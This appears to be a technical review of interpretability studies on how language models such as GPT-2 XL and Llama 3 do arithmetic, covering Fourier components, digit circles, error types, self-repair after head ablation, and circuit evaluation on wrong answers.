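Let $x$ be the output of one layer and $W_U$ the rows of the output matrix for the numbers 0 to 520. Then $W_U x$ is the layer's direct effect on the logits of those numbers. A matrix $F$ converts these logits into the strengths of the waves, and a matrix $B$ selects the waves to remove. The filter replaces $x$ with the closest vector $y$ that contains none of them:

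$$\min_y \|x - y\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad B F W_U\, y = 0$$

The solution projects $x$ onto the space of outputs that satisfy the constraint. This gives $y = N N^\top x$, where the columns of the matrix $N$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span that space. For example, if outputs had two numbers and only the first affected the unwanted waves, the filter would turn (3, 2) into (0, 2).

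| Waves removed | From the MLPs | From the attention layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (size) | 35.89% | 99.12% | 5.94% |
| Fast (remainder) | 98.10% | 78.36% | 27.08% |

The table gives accuracy after each filter; without a filter, accuracy is 99.74%. The model depends mostly on the MLPs for the size of the answer and on the attention layers for its remainder. One sentence in the paper's ablation section swaps the roles of the slow and fast waves, but the results and the rest of the paper are consistent with the roles given here.

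General damage from filtering is unlikely to explain this pattern. The fast filter removes at least four times as many waves as the slow one, yet applying it to the MLPs lowers accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, compared with 63.9 for the slow filter. Zhou and colleagues do not report the effect of removing randomly chosen directions, which would have tested this directly.

The last column shows that the roles of the attention and MLP layers overlap. Removing the fast waves from the attention layers lowers accuracy by 21.4 points and removing them from the MLPs lowers it by 1.6, but removing them from both lowers it by 72.7. The MLPs must therefore also supply the remainder, though removing their fast waves causes a large loss only when the attention layers no longer supply it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of layer contribute to the remainder. Attention also seems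 to supply some information about the size of the answer, which they attribute to the MLPs alone. Accuracy is 35.89% when only the MLPs lose their slow waves and falls to 5.94% when the attention layers lose theirs too.

The filter is a form of zero ablation and has the same weakness. Sums of two numbers between 0 and 260 cluster around 260, so the slow waves probably have a nonzero average. Removing them would remove both the model's general tendency toward mid-range answers and the information about the particular sum. Replacing the waves with their average would show how much of the 63.9-point loss comes from losing that general tendency.

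Filters that barely change accuracy can still cause several times as many errors. Removing the high-frequency components from the MLPs, for example, raises the error rate from 0.26% to 1.90%, or from about nine wrong answers to 65.

### The two kinds of wrong answer

When Zhou and colleagues removed the low-frequency Fourier components from the MLPs, the model's wrong answers were off by multiples of 10, such as 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. When they removed the high-frequency components from the attention layers, every wrong answer was within 5 of the right one.

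A made-up calculation for 15 + 93 shows why. Suppose the slow waves peak at 107, just below the correct answer of 108. They add 5 to the logit at 107 and 0.1 less for each step away from it. The fast waves have periods of 2, 5 and 10, and each peaks correctly at 108, where it adds 1.

| Candidate answer | Slow waves add | Fast waves add | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 7.1 |
| 106 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 5.4 |
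| 107 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| 108 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| 109 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 118 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 6.9 |

With both kinds of wave, the model correctly answers 108. Without the fast waves, 107 has the highest score, so the answer is off by one. Without the slow waves, every number that ends in 8 gets the same score, and small contributions from elsewhere in the model can determine the answer. It might then be 118, which has the right last digit but is 10 too large.

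A model that lacks strong fast waves also makes near misses without a filter. Zhou and colleagues trained a second GPT-2 XL on the same sums, starting from random weights, and its layers showed no strong fast waves. It reached 94.44% accuracy, and all its answers were within 2 of the right one. This supports the link between the remainder signal and near misses, although the two models may differ in other ways.

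The link between the size signal and errors that are multiples of 10 has weaker support outside the ablation. Zhou and colleagues gave other models sums to solve, with four worked examples in the prompt for GPT-J and Phi-2. They found that 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of Phi-2's were multiples of 10. The share was 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which received no examples, and 87% for PaLM-2. A random answer would be off by a multiple of 10 about a tenth of the time. GPT-J and Phi-2 also have strong fast waves in their late layers. But the researchers didn't filter any of these models, so they did not test whether a weak size signal in the MLPs caused the errors.

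### Whether attention computes the remainder

Zhou and colleagues describe the attention layers as performing modular addition, which means computing the remainder of the sum. This seems to conflict with Stolfo and colleagues' account, in which attention only carries the numbers to the last position. If attention outputs contained mainly the result, swapping them between two sums with the same result should have had little effect, but in GPT-J the effect remained.

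The two findings may be compatible, because the filter shows which layers add the remainder signal to the residual stream but not which layers computed it. Attention heads can attend to the current position, where earlier MLPs may already have computed part of the answer. Attention layer 40 could therefore be strengthening a remainder that an earlier MLP computed. In that case, filtering attention would cause near misses even though an MLP did the addition.

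A researcher could test whether attention depends on the MLPs for the remainder by filtering the fast waves out of the outputs of the MLPs before layer 40, then measuring how strong those waves still are in the output of attention layer 40. If the waves disappeared, attention would be depending on the MLPs. Zhou and colleagues filtered all the layers of a given kind at once, so their results can't answer this question.

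### GPT-2 XL before training on sums

The original GPT-2 XL has the same design but almost none of this ability. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, tested it on prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =". It correctly answered 8% of 500 sums with numbers up to 99, and none of another 500 with numbers up to 520. GPT-NeoX-20B, a larger model, scored 97% and 79%.

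The logit lens was applied to GPT-NeoX-20B's residual stream at the last position, after each attention layer and after each MLP. One of the numbers in the question often became the top token after an attention layer, but neither ever ranked among the top tokens after an MLP. The right answer appeared only in the late layers.

In GPT-2 XL, the top predictions after attention and after the MLPs were very similar, and the numbers in the question appeared in both. The model favoured number tokens from the first layer on, before it could have identified the task. On the harder sums, its top number came closer in size to the right answer in the middle and later layers, then moved away again.

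Baeumel and colleagues state in their main text that GPT-2 XL lacks the division of labour between attention and MLPs, but in the appendix they only suspect this. The weaker claim fits the evidence better. The lens reads the running total of layer outputs, so similar readings before and after an MLP may only mean that the MLP did not change the top token. Zhou and colleagues looked at what each layer adds, which is better suited to comparing the roles of attention and MLPs. GPT-NeoX-20B also differs from GPT-2 XL in size, training text and layer arrangement, any of which could explain the contrast.

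The original GPT-2 XL may not have a faulty part. Zhou and colleagues got it to add accurately only after training it for 50 passes through 27,400 sums, and nothing in either study suggests that a single head or MLP had caused its earlier errors. The drift away from the right magnitude in the last layers would be worth examining, but a rough estimate of magnitude is not enough to produce an exact answer.

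GPT-2's number embeddings are probably good enough for addition. Zhou and colleagues found strong waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of GPT-2 XL. They then trained GPT-2 small on addition, starting from random weights, and it reached only 53.95% accuracy. When they instead kept the original GPT-2 small's token embeddings fixed and trained all the other weights from random values, accuracy reached 100% in all five runs. So a model of this size can learn to add with the embeddings GPT-2 already has, but the original model lacks layers that use them for addition.

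### Many weak rules in the MLP neurons

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, none of which had received extra training on arithmetic. Their detailed results are for Llama 3 8B, in which three attention heads are important for all four arithmetic operations. Head 16.21 copies the first number to the last position, head 15.13 copies the second number and head 2.2 copies the operator. This supports the earlier view that attention carries the numbers.

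The late MLPs then produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each, or 1.5%, are enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. Each neuron follows a simple rule. On 226 − 68, one neuron in layer 24 raises the logits of numbers between 150 and 180, and another responds because the answer ends in 8. Each rule adds a little to the logit of 158, and together they make it the top answer. Other neurons respond to one of the operands, for example when it ends in 8.

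Nikankin and colleagues tested these rules by zeroing all the neurons that follow a given rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on questions where the rule applied, and by less on other questions. The model could often still answer correctly without one rule because other rules supported the same answer.

Nikankin and colleagues consider the waves that Zhou and colleagues found to be only part of the mechanism. In both accounts, a model combines rough size with remainders. Rules for a range of answers do roughly the same job as slow waves, and rules for a last digit or a remainder do the same job as fast ones. But Nikankin and colleagues place both kinds of rule in the MLPs, while removing fast waves from GPT-2 XL did much more harm in the attention layers than in the MLPs. Training on a single task may have changed how GPT-2 XL divides the work between them.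 It's also possible that its attention layers pass on remainders from the MLPs.

GPT-J would be the best model for resolving this, because all three research groups studied it. Filtering its attention layers and MLPs separately would show whether the pattern in GPT-2 XL depends on the extra training. Finding where the remainder is computed is harder and would require applying the filter layer by layer.

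Nikankin and colleagues also looked for the cause of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers by comparing 50 questions it answered correctly with 50 it answered incorrectly. On average, more rule-following neurons applied to the failed questions, but their total contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly lower. The errors therefore seem to come from rules giving the right answer too little support, rather than from too few rules applying.

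Nikankin and colleagues measured only what the neurons add to the right answer's logit, so this comparison leaves out the wrong answer's logit, which is the other half of the error margin. Suppose the neurons add 10 to the logit of 108 on a typical question the model gets right, but 9 on one it gets wrong. If they also add 11 to the logit of 118 on the failed question, that may matter more than the missing 1. Measuring both logits would show whether the model's errors come from weak support for the right answer or from rules that favour a wrong one.

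### Errors in single digits

Errors that are multiples of 10 can also be explained without a separate signal for size. Levy and Geva (2025) argue in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that models represent each digit separately and sometimes get one wrong. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, they say a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834.

In a test on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with answers below 1,000, most of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last one.

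In a second test, the model had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit. It made errors on 8% of the pairs that differed in the hundreds digit, 3% of those that differed in the tens and 6% of those that differed in the last digit. If it compared the numbers' values, it should have made the fewest errors on pairs that differed in the hundreds, where the gap is largest.

Levy and Geva then trained probes, small models that read a value from the network's internal vectors. Each probe placed a digit on a circle, with ten equally spaced points for 0 to 9. Together, the probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B, averaged over layers 3 and up. A probe that placed the whole number on one large circle succeeded less than 1% of the time.

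The circle for the last digit is the same as the wave with a period of 10. For example, 8, 98 and 108 all fall on the same point of the circle and at the same height of the wave. The accounts therefore agree on the last digit but differ on the others. On the circle for the tens digit, 101 and 108 share a point and 110 falls on the next one, so the position changes in jumps, whereas a slow wave changes a little with every number.

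To test whether Llama 3 8B uses the circles, Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should add 5 to it, modulo 10. For example, changing the tens digit in "375 + 0 =" should give 325. This produced exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and came close about half the time. A random number would match about 0.1% of the time, so the digit circles clearly affect the answer. Levy and Geva acknowledge that the many failures suggest the model also has other information about the number.

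### Errors that appear in stages

A model that outputs one digit at a time can make the same kind of mistake for another reason. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained tiny models with one or two layers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, then tested them on larger numbers. The training set contained every combination of two digits and a carry, so the models had seen every case that can arise in a single column.

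A one-layer model got 92% of the original sums right but only 0.08% when the same sums were padded with extra zeros, as in "049+007=0056" instead of "49+07=056". Adding sums in the longer format to the training data raised the second figure to 44%. On true three-digit sums, the model then treated the hundreds digit as a marker for a carry. This rule had worked perfectly on the sums it had learned, because their hundreds digit was always 0 or 1.

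Shintani added examples that targeted the carry mistake, and the model's preference for the carry marker reversed. Repeating the same amount of old data did not reverse it. The model now often got the first two digits right but the last two wrong. Further examples, which taught the last digits together with the correct first ones, raised accuracy from 31–42% to 54–70%, depending on the type of sum.

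After the same training, when the two-layer model got the first two digits right but the answer wrong, the error was in the tens digit alone in 95% to 97% of cases. On average, that digit was too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did. Examples aimed at this error raised accuracy on the hardest type of sum from 66% to 82%.

Shintani did not trace a full circuit, and such small models may fail differently from GPT-2. But the experiment shows that fixing one cause of an error can expose another. If accuracy on three-digit sums stayed at zero after a researcher corrected the extra zeros, the format could still have contributed to the errors.

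### What an error of ten can mean

An answer with the right last digit but the wrong size could come from at least three faults. The carry errors that Bie and colleagues found in frontier models can also produce such answers, such as 20 for 11 + 19, which is off by exactly 10. The form of a single wrong answer therefore can't show that the MLPs are at fault, but a large set of wrong answers might, because the faults should produce different patterns of errors.

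| Possible fault | Main evidence | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Weak size signal in the MLPs | GPT-2 XL trained on sums (Zhou and colleagues) | Errors can change several digits at once, as in 208 for 198 |
| One digit wrong | Llama 3 8B (Levy and Geva) | 188 or 148 for 198, but rarely 208 |
| Carry handled wrongly | Tiny models trained on sums (Shintani) | The direction of the error depends on whether a column carries |

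Answers just below or above a multiple of 100 are the most useful for distinguishing a weak size signal from errors in single digits. If the right answer is 198, adding 10 changes two digits, while subtracting 10 changes only one. A model with a weak size signal should give 208 about as often as 188, provided the signal is not biased in one direction, while a model that gets single digits wrong should give 188 much more often. Researchers could test for carry errors by comparing sums with the same answer but different carries, such as 152 + 46 and 149 + 49. Only the second requires a carry from the ones column, so a dropped carry could explain an answer of 188 to the second sum but not to the first.

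Near misses are easier to interpret, but they do not show that the error came from the attention layers either. In Llama 3 8B, the neurons that make a particular last digit more likely are in the MLPs, so damage there might also cause near misses. In GPT-2 XL, a near miss could begin in an MLP that passes a wrong remainder to the attention layers.

Zhou and colleagues established the two error types by removing signals from a model that almost always adds correctly. They did not report whether the slow or fast waves were weak on the roughly nine sums the model got wrong with no signals removed. Nine errors are too few for a reliable comparison, but a copy saved earlier in training would make more. Researchers could sort that copy's errors into near misses and errors that are multiples of 10, then measure the waves in each group. If Zhou and colleagues are right about the source of the errors,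 the fast waves should be weak or misplaced on the near misses, and the slow waves on the errors that are multiples of 10.

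## When other components make up for an ablated head

Ablating a head that drives a wrong answer can have little effect, because later components may change their output and restore most of what the head had added. Researchers call this self-repair. It is one possible reason why ablating head 0.1 barely affected performance on numeral sequences in the intact GPT-2 small but greatly reduced it in the pruned circuit.

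### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the part of a logit's change that the head's own direct effect does not explain:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here Δlogit is the change in a token's logit after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect on that token. If the direct effect falls by 2.0 but the logit falls by only 0.5, the self-repair is −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5, so later components have made up for three quarters of the loss.

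Rushing and Nanda track the correct next token, but the formula works for any token, including a wrong number. In this made-up example, the model answers "7 + 5 =" with 13, and one head adds 2.0 to the logit of "13".

| Run | Logit of "12" | Logit of "13" | Error margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.0 | 10.8 | 0.8 | 13 |
| Only the head's direct effect removed | 10.0 | 8.8 | −1.2 | 12 |
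| Head ablated, later components react | 10.0 | 10.3 | 0.3 | 13 |

Ablating the head would have corrected the answer, but because of self-repair the model still answers 13. A researcher who recorded only the answers would conclude that the head played no part in the error.

A head can also cause an error by lowering the logit of the right answer. Self-repair is then negative when later components offset the ablation. For example, if the head lowers the logit of "12" by 1.0 and ablating it raises that logit by only 0.4, the self-repair is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6. But if the head had been raising a token's logit, a negative value means that the logit fell by more than the head's contribution, so the ablation also reduced later components' contribution to that logit.

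### Backup and negative heads in the indirect-object circuit

The best-known example comes from indirect object identification, a name-prediction task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Over 100,000 prompts, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, and it was higher in 99.3% of prompts.

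A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that carry out this procedure.

| Type of head | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record which token came just before each position |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before |
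| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same repetition, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little until the name movers are missing |

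Ablating all three name movers, the heads that supply the answer, reduced the right name's lead by only 5%. When Wang and colleagues repeated their path patching on the altered model, several heads that had barely mattered before now raised the right name's logit. The negative heads also suppressed it less, and head 10.7 began to raise it. The researchers classified a head as a backup if it was outside the other groups and its effect exceeded 2%, a choice they call arbitrary. Eight heads qualified, but only four of them closely resemble the name movers.

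*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) reports that ablating the name movers increases the effect of head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31 and turns that of head 10.7 positive, at 0.27. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that ablating the three name movers reduced the right name's lead by only 0.28, from 2.57. Ablating them together with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

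None of these experiments used numbers, but similar heads could hide the source of a numerical error. If a model is about to answer 13 incorrectly, a negative head may be suppressing "13". Ablating the head that promotes "13" would then also weaken this suppression, so the logit for "13" would fall less than expected.

### Compensation between layers

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 developed backups because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. So dropout is not necessary for self-repair, although it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

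McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts that the model could complete correctly, such as one about Honus Wagner's sport. They resample-ablated one whole attention layer or MLP at a time, using 15 other prompts for each ablation, and compared every layer's direct effect on the model's top token before and after. For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because ablation removes the layer's direct effect and may also disrupt later layers.

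Two reactions explain the difference. A later attention layer (layer 20 in the examples shown) contributed more than before, and late MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit lowered it by less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two reactions restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention accounted for more of the response after ablations in early layers, while MLPs accounted for almost all of it after an ablation at layer 23 of 32.

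McGrath and colleagues tracked the model's top token, so their method would work just as well on a wrong answer. None of these studies tested whether wrong answers recover as strongly as right ones.

### Normalisation and opposing neurons

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of one type of prompt. Their main experiment used resample ablation on Pythia-1B across a million tokens, and they repeated it on other models, including GPT-2 small and medium. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the tokens where they had their largest direct effects.

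The repair was usually partial and varied widely between tokens. Some tokens showed hardly any, while on others the logit rose even though the ablated head had been supporting it. So if a researcher ablates a head on 50 wrong sums and corrects 20 of them, the other 30 errors may still have the same source but more self-repair.

Part of the repair comes from the divisor in the final normalisation. A head that agrees with the rest of the model makes this divisor larger, so ablating the head makes it smaller and amplifies all the remaining logits. For a head with nothing after it except the normalisation, Rushing and Nanda derive

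$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it. Suppose the logit is 15, the direct effect falls by 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in the divisor has made up for more than half the loss.

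This mechanism offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as only a rough indication. Zero ablation triggers the mechanism most reliably. For one head in Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on every token they examined under zero ablation, on 98.75% under mean ablation and on 90.66% under resample ablation.

Normalisation is less of a problem for the error margin than for a single logit. Apart from constant terms, the new divisor multiplies all logits by the same factor, so a 2% change turns a margin of −1.2 into about −1.22. This rescaling alone can't reverse the order of two tokens.

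Neurons that oppose a head can distort an error analysis by making the head's direct effect look smaller under ablation. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit of "13" and a neuron in a later MLP subtracts 0.7 in response. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of neurons in the final MLP often account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But the neurons differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of tokens. A list of compensating neurons from one set of sums may therefore not apply to another.

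### Why single-head effects do not add up

Ablating a head can look equally harmless whether a backup starts contributing or an opposing component stops. In another made-up example, head A again adds 2.0 to the logit of "13", and the baseline error margin is 0.8. In one version, head B is a backup that adds 1.5 only when A is missing. In the other, B opposes A and subtracts 1.5 only while A is present.

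| Heads ablated | Change in logit of "13" if B is a backup | Change if B is a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0 | +1.5 |
| A and B | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Sum of the two single effects | −0.5 | +1.0 |

Ablating A alone gives the same result whether B is a backup or a counterweight, and in both cases the effect of ablating both heads differs from the sum of the single effects. If B is a backup, ablating both lowers the margin to −1.2 and the model answers 12, so A was a source of the error and B was compensating for its loss. If B is a counterweight, ablating both leaves the margin at 0.3 and the model still answers 13. The small effect of ablating A then accurately measures its influence, because A normally adds only 0.5 to "13" once B's response is included.

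The effects of ablating two heads separately can also add up to more than the effect of ablating both together. If head A only passes a number to head B, and B then raises the logit of "13" by 2.0, ablating A, B or both lowers that logit by 2.0. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* found this kind of dependence in all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier head that supplies it with information.

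The negative heads in GPT-2 small are a measured example. In the isolated circuit of Wang and colleagues, the correct name's lead was 3.13 without head 11.10, 3.27 without head 10.7 and 4.07 without either. They give two values for the lead in the unaltered circuit, 2.62 and about 3.10. With either value, removing both heads increases the lead by more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone. The joint increase is 1.45 compared with a sum of 1.16 if the starting value is 2.62, and about 0.97 compared with 0.20 if it is 3.10.

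*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) found that ablating head 9.9 or 10.0 alone had almost no visible effect, but ablating pairs that included them had a clear effect. Both heads are among the three main name movers.

Researchers disagree about what the compensating components are doing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they do not switch on after an ablation but respond all the time, in proportion to the signal they oppose. To test this, they varied the strength λ of a signal. A value of 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes it, and −1 replaces it with the signal from a matched prompt with the opposite answer. They describe the contribution of a later component $r$ to the answer as

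$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the signal, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is negative for a counterweight. If a component were a backup with a switch, its contribution would stay flat as the signal weakened and then rise. If it responded in proportion, its contribution would follow a straight line.

In four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 later components had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths well, though Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might also fit. In the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

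Both descriptions can fit the same component. A component with $\text{own}_r = 0.3$ and $\gamma_r = -0.3$ contributes nothing normally and 0.3 after the ablation, so it looks like a dormant backup even though its response is proportional. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* found roughly this change in head 10.2. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) observed both kinds of response at once in Pythia-410M. As the experiment removed, one by one, ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, the backup heads contributed more and the heads that suppress copying became almost inactive.

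If B still supports a wrong number after A is ablated, any attempt to remove the error has to include B.

### One head or many in Gemma

In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) found a disagreement of this kind in a numerical task. Three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters received an arithmetic word problem and a worked solution, and had to write only the final answer. Liu ranked heads by how much they attended to the right answer in the solution, then ablated them on other problems. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

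| Model | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Head 14.4 alone: −19.4 | Head 14.4 alone: −0.5; top 20 heads: −52 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Top 5 heads: −20 | At most −6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Top 5 heads: 0; top 20 heads: −77.5 | Top 20 heads: −33.5 |

Zero ablation makes head 14.4 look like the main component in Gemma. Mean ablation suggests that this head hardly matters by itself and that the model relies on many heads together. If each of the 20 heads had lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, the total drop would have been 10 points, far less than the 52-point drop.

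Most of the 19.4-point drop probably came from the loss of the head's usual average output, which mean ablation preserves, though Liu describes the mean-ablation results as exploratory. Other heads may also have made up for the missing information, but Liu did not compare direct and total effects, so the experiment does not measure this self-repair. The large joint effect could also arise without self-repair. If each ablation weakens the right answer slightly, accuracy may stay high until enough heads are missing and then fall quickly. For example, Qwen's accuracy under zero ablation was 85.5% without 14 heads and 67.5% without 15.

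The heads in this experiment are more likely to copy a wrong number than to compute one. When the models wrote their own solutions, their final answer matched the last number in the solution 96% to 97% of the time overall, and at least 90% of the time when the answer was wrong. Ablating the heads that copy the number might remove the wrong answer, but the mistake would still be in the solution.

Liu also changed the solutions themselves. When Liu replaced the right final answer with a wrong number, Qwen answered only 7.6% of problems correctly, although the earlier steps were still right. When Liu cut the solution off before the answer first appeared, accuracy was 39.9%. The model usually copied a number if one was available, but with the wrong number removed, another mechanism could sometimes complete the calculation.

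### Looking for hidden heads, and what it costs

The check that needs the least compute compares each head's direct effect on the error margin with its total effect. The direct effects come from the baseline run, so a researcher who has already ablated all 144 heads of GPT-2 small needs no further runs. If a head directly adds 2.0 to the margin but ablating it changes the margin by only 0.5, other components may be making up for it. Measuring every component's direct effect again during the ablated run shows which ones changed in response. The comparison misses compensation for a head that acts only through other components, because such a head has almost no direct effect.

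A researcher can also prevent self-repair by holding the later components, or only the normalisation, at their baseline values. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalisation, using path patching and avoiding zero ablation. Freezing isolates the head's own contribution but doesn't show what the model would do without the head. If an ablation corrects a sum only while the later components are frozen, the error may return when those components are allowed to change.

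Blocking one path may also fail to trigger the compensation a researcher wants to study. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* found that the backup heads in Pythia-410M contributed more after the retrieval heads were fully ablated, but not after only the retrieval heads' direct contribution was removed from the inputs of selected later heads.

Ablating pairs of heads reveals interactions directly, but it takes far more runs. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three. At the speed of Huang's sweep of single heads, testing all the pairs would take nearly four hours. Testing pairs might still miss interactions like those in the indirect-object circuit, where eight backup heads can compensate for three name movers.

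Gong and colleagues reduce the number of runs by starting from a suspected group of heads. They ablate each other head twice, once with the group in place and once without it, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows when the group is removed. With three suspected heads and 141 others, this takes 284 runs. In the indirect-object circuit, the method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single-head ablation. The figure fell to about 40% when the starting group was a different set of three heads that did similar damage, so the method depends on starting from the right group.

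The score measures how much the model's whole output changes but not the direction of the change, so a high-ranking head might support the wrong number, the right one or neither. To study an error, a researcher would also need to record how the error margin changes.

Varying the replacement value can show whether a later component reacts gradually or switches on. It requires a matched prompt, and testing five values takes five times as many runs as testing one. It also shows how strong an ordinary ablation is. Ahmad and colleagues convert a replacement value $v$ to their scale with

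$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between the component's outputs on the two prompts, and $\Delta$ is its output on the matched prompt minus its output on the original one. Take a head that outputs 11 on the original prompt and 9 on the matched one. Replacing 11 with the average, 10, gives λ = 0, which removes the signal. Replacing it with 9 gives −1, which reverses the signal. Replacing it with 0 gives −10, a reversal ten times as strong.

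If we swap the two prompts, replacing 9 with 0 gives +10, so zero ablation amplifies the signal tenfold instead of removing it. This could easily happen in GPT-2, where average outputs are often far from zero. Ahmad and colleagues found linear responses only between −1 and 1, so later components may react differently to such a strong intervention than to ordinary changes in the head's output.

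## Whether a circuit that explains right answers also explains wrong ones

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which measures how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour after they ablate everything else. Faithfulness is an average over many prompts. If the model answers most of them correctly, a circuit can score well while leaving out the parts that cause the mistakes.

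Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. Their circuits for GPT-2 small reproduced nearly all of the model's right answers but usually fewer than half of its wrong ones. These tests used the indirect-object task, where the answers are people's names, not numbers. The study's only arithmetic results come from Llama-3.1 8B, a much larger model.

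### Scoring right and wrong answers separately

Zhang and colleagues first run the full model and sort the prompts by whether it answers correctly. Then they run the circuit and count how often it gives the same answer as the model in each group:

$$A_{\text{ok}} = P(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M = y) \qquad A_{\text{err}} = P(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M \neq y)$$

Here $y$ is the right answer, $\hat{y}_M$ is the model's answer and $\hat{y}_C$ is the circuit's. The first quantity is correct agreement. The second is error agreement, which requires the circuit to give the same wrong answer as the model. For example, if the model answers "7 + 5 =" with 13, a circuit that answers 12 or 14 disagrees with it.

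In this made-up example, the model answers 10 of 1,000 prompts incorrectly. The lead is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's, so it is negative when the model is wrong.

| Model's answer | Prompts | Model's average lead | Circuit's average lead | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 990 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 985 (99.5%) |
| Wrong | 10 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 3.96 | 3.87 | 986 (98.6%) |

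The circuit's average lead is 97.9% of the model's, although the circuit misses nine of the ten errors. If it had reproduced all ten with the model's lead of −0.5, its score would have been slightly lower, at 97.5%. A researcher who chose between the two circuits by average lead would pick the one that can't explain the errors.

### Which errors the GPT-2 circuits reproduce

GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 test prompts. Zhang and colleagues kept all 884 and a sample of 10,000 correctly answered prompts. They tested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand and circuits found by three algorithms. ACDC tries removing each connection in turn and leaves it out if the output barely changes, EAP-IG estimates each connection's effect from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. The table gives the results under mean ablation.

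| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

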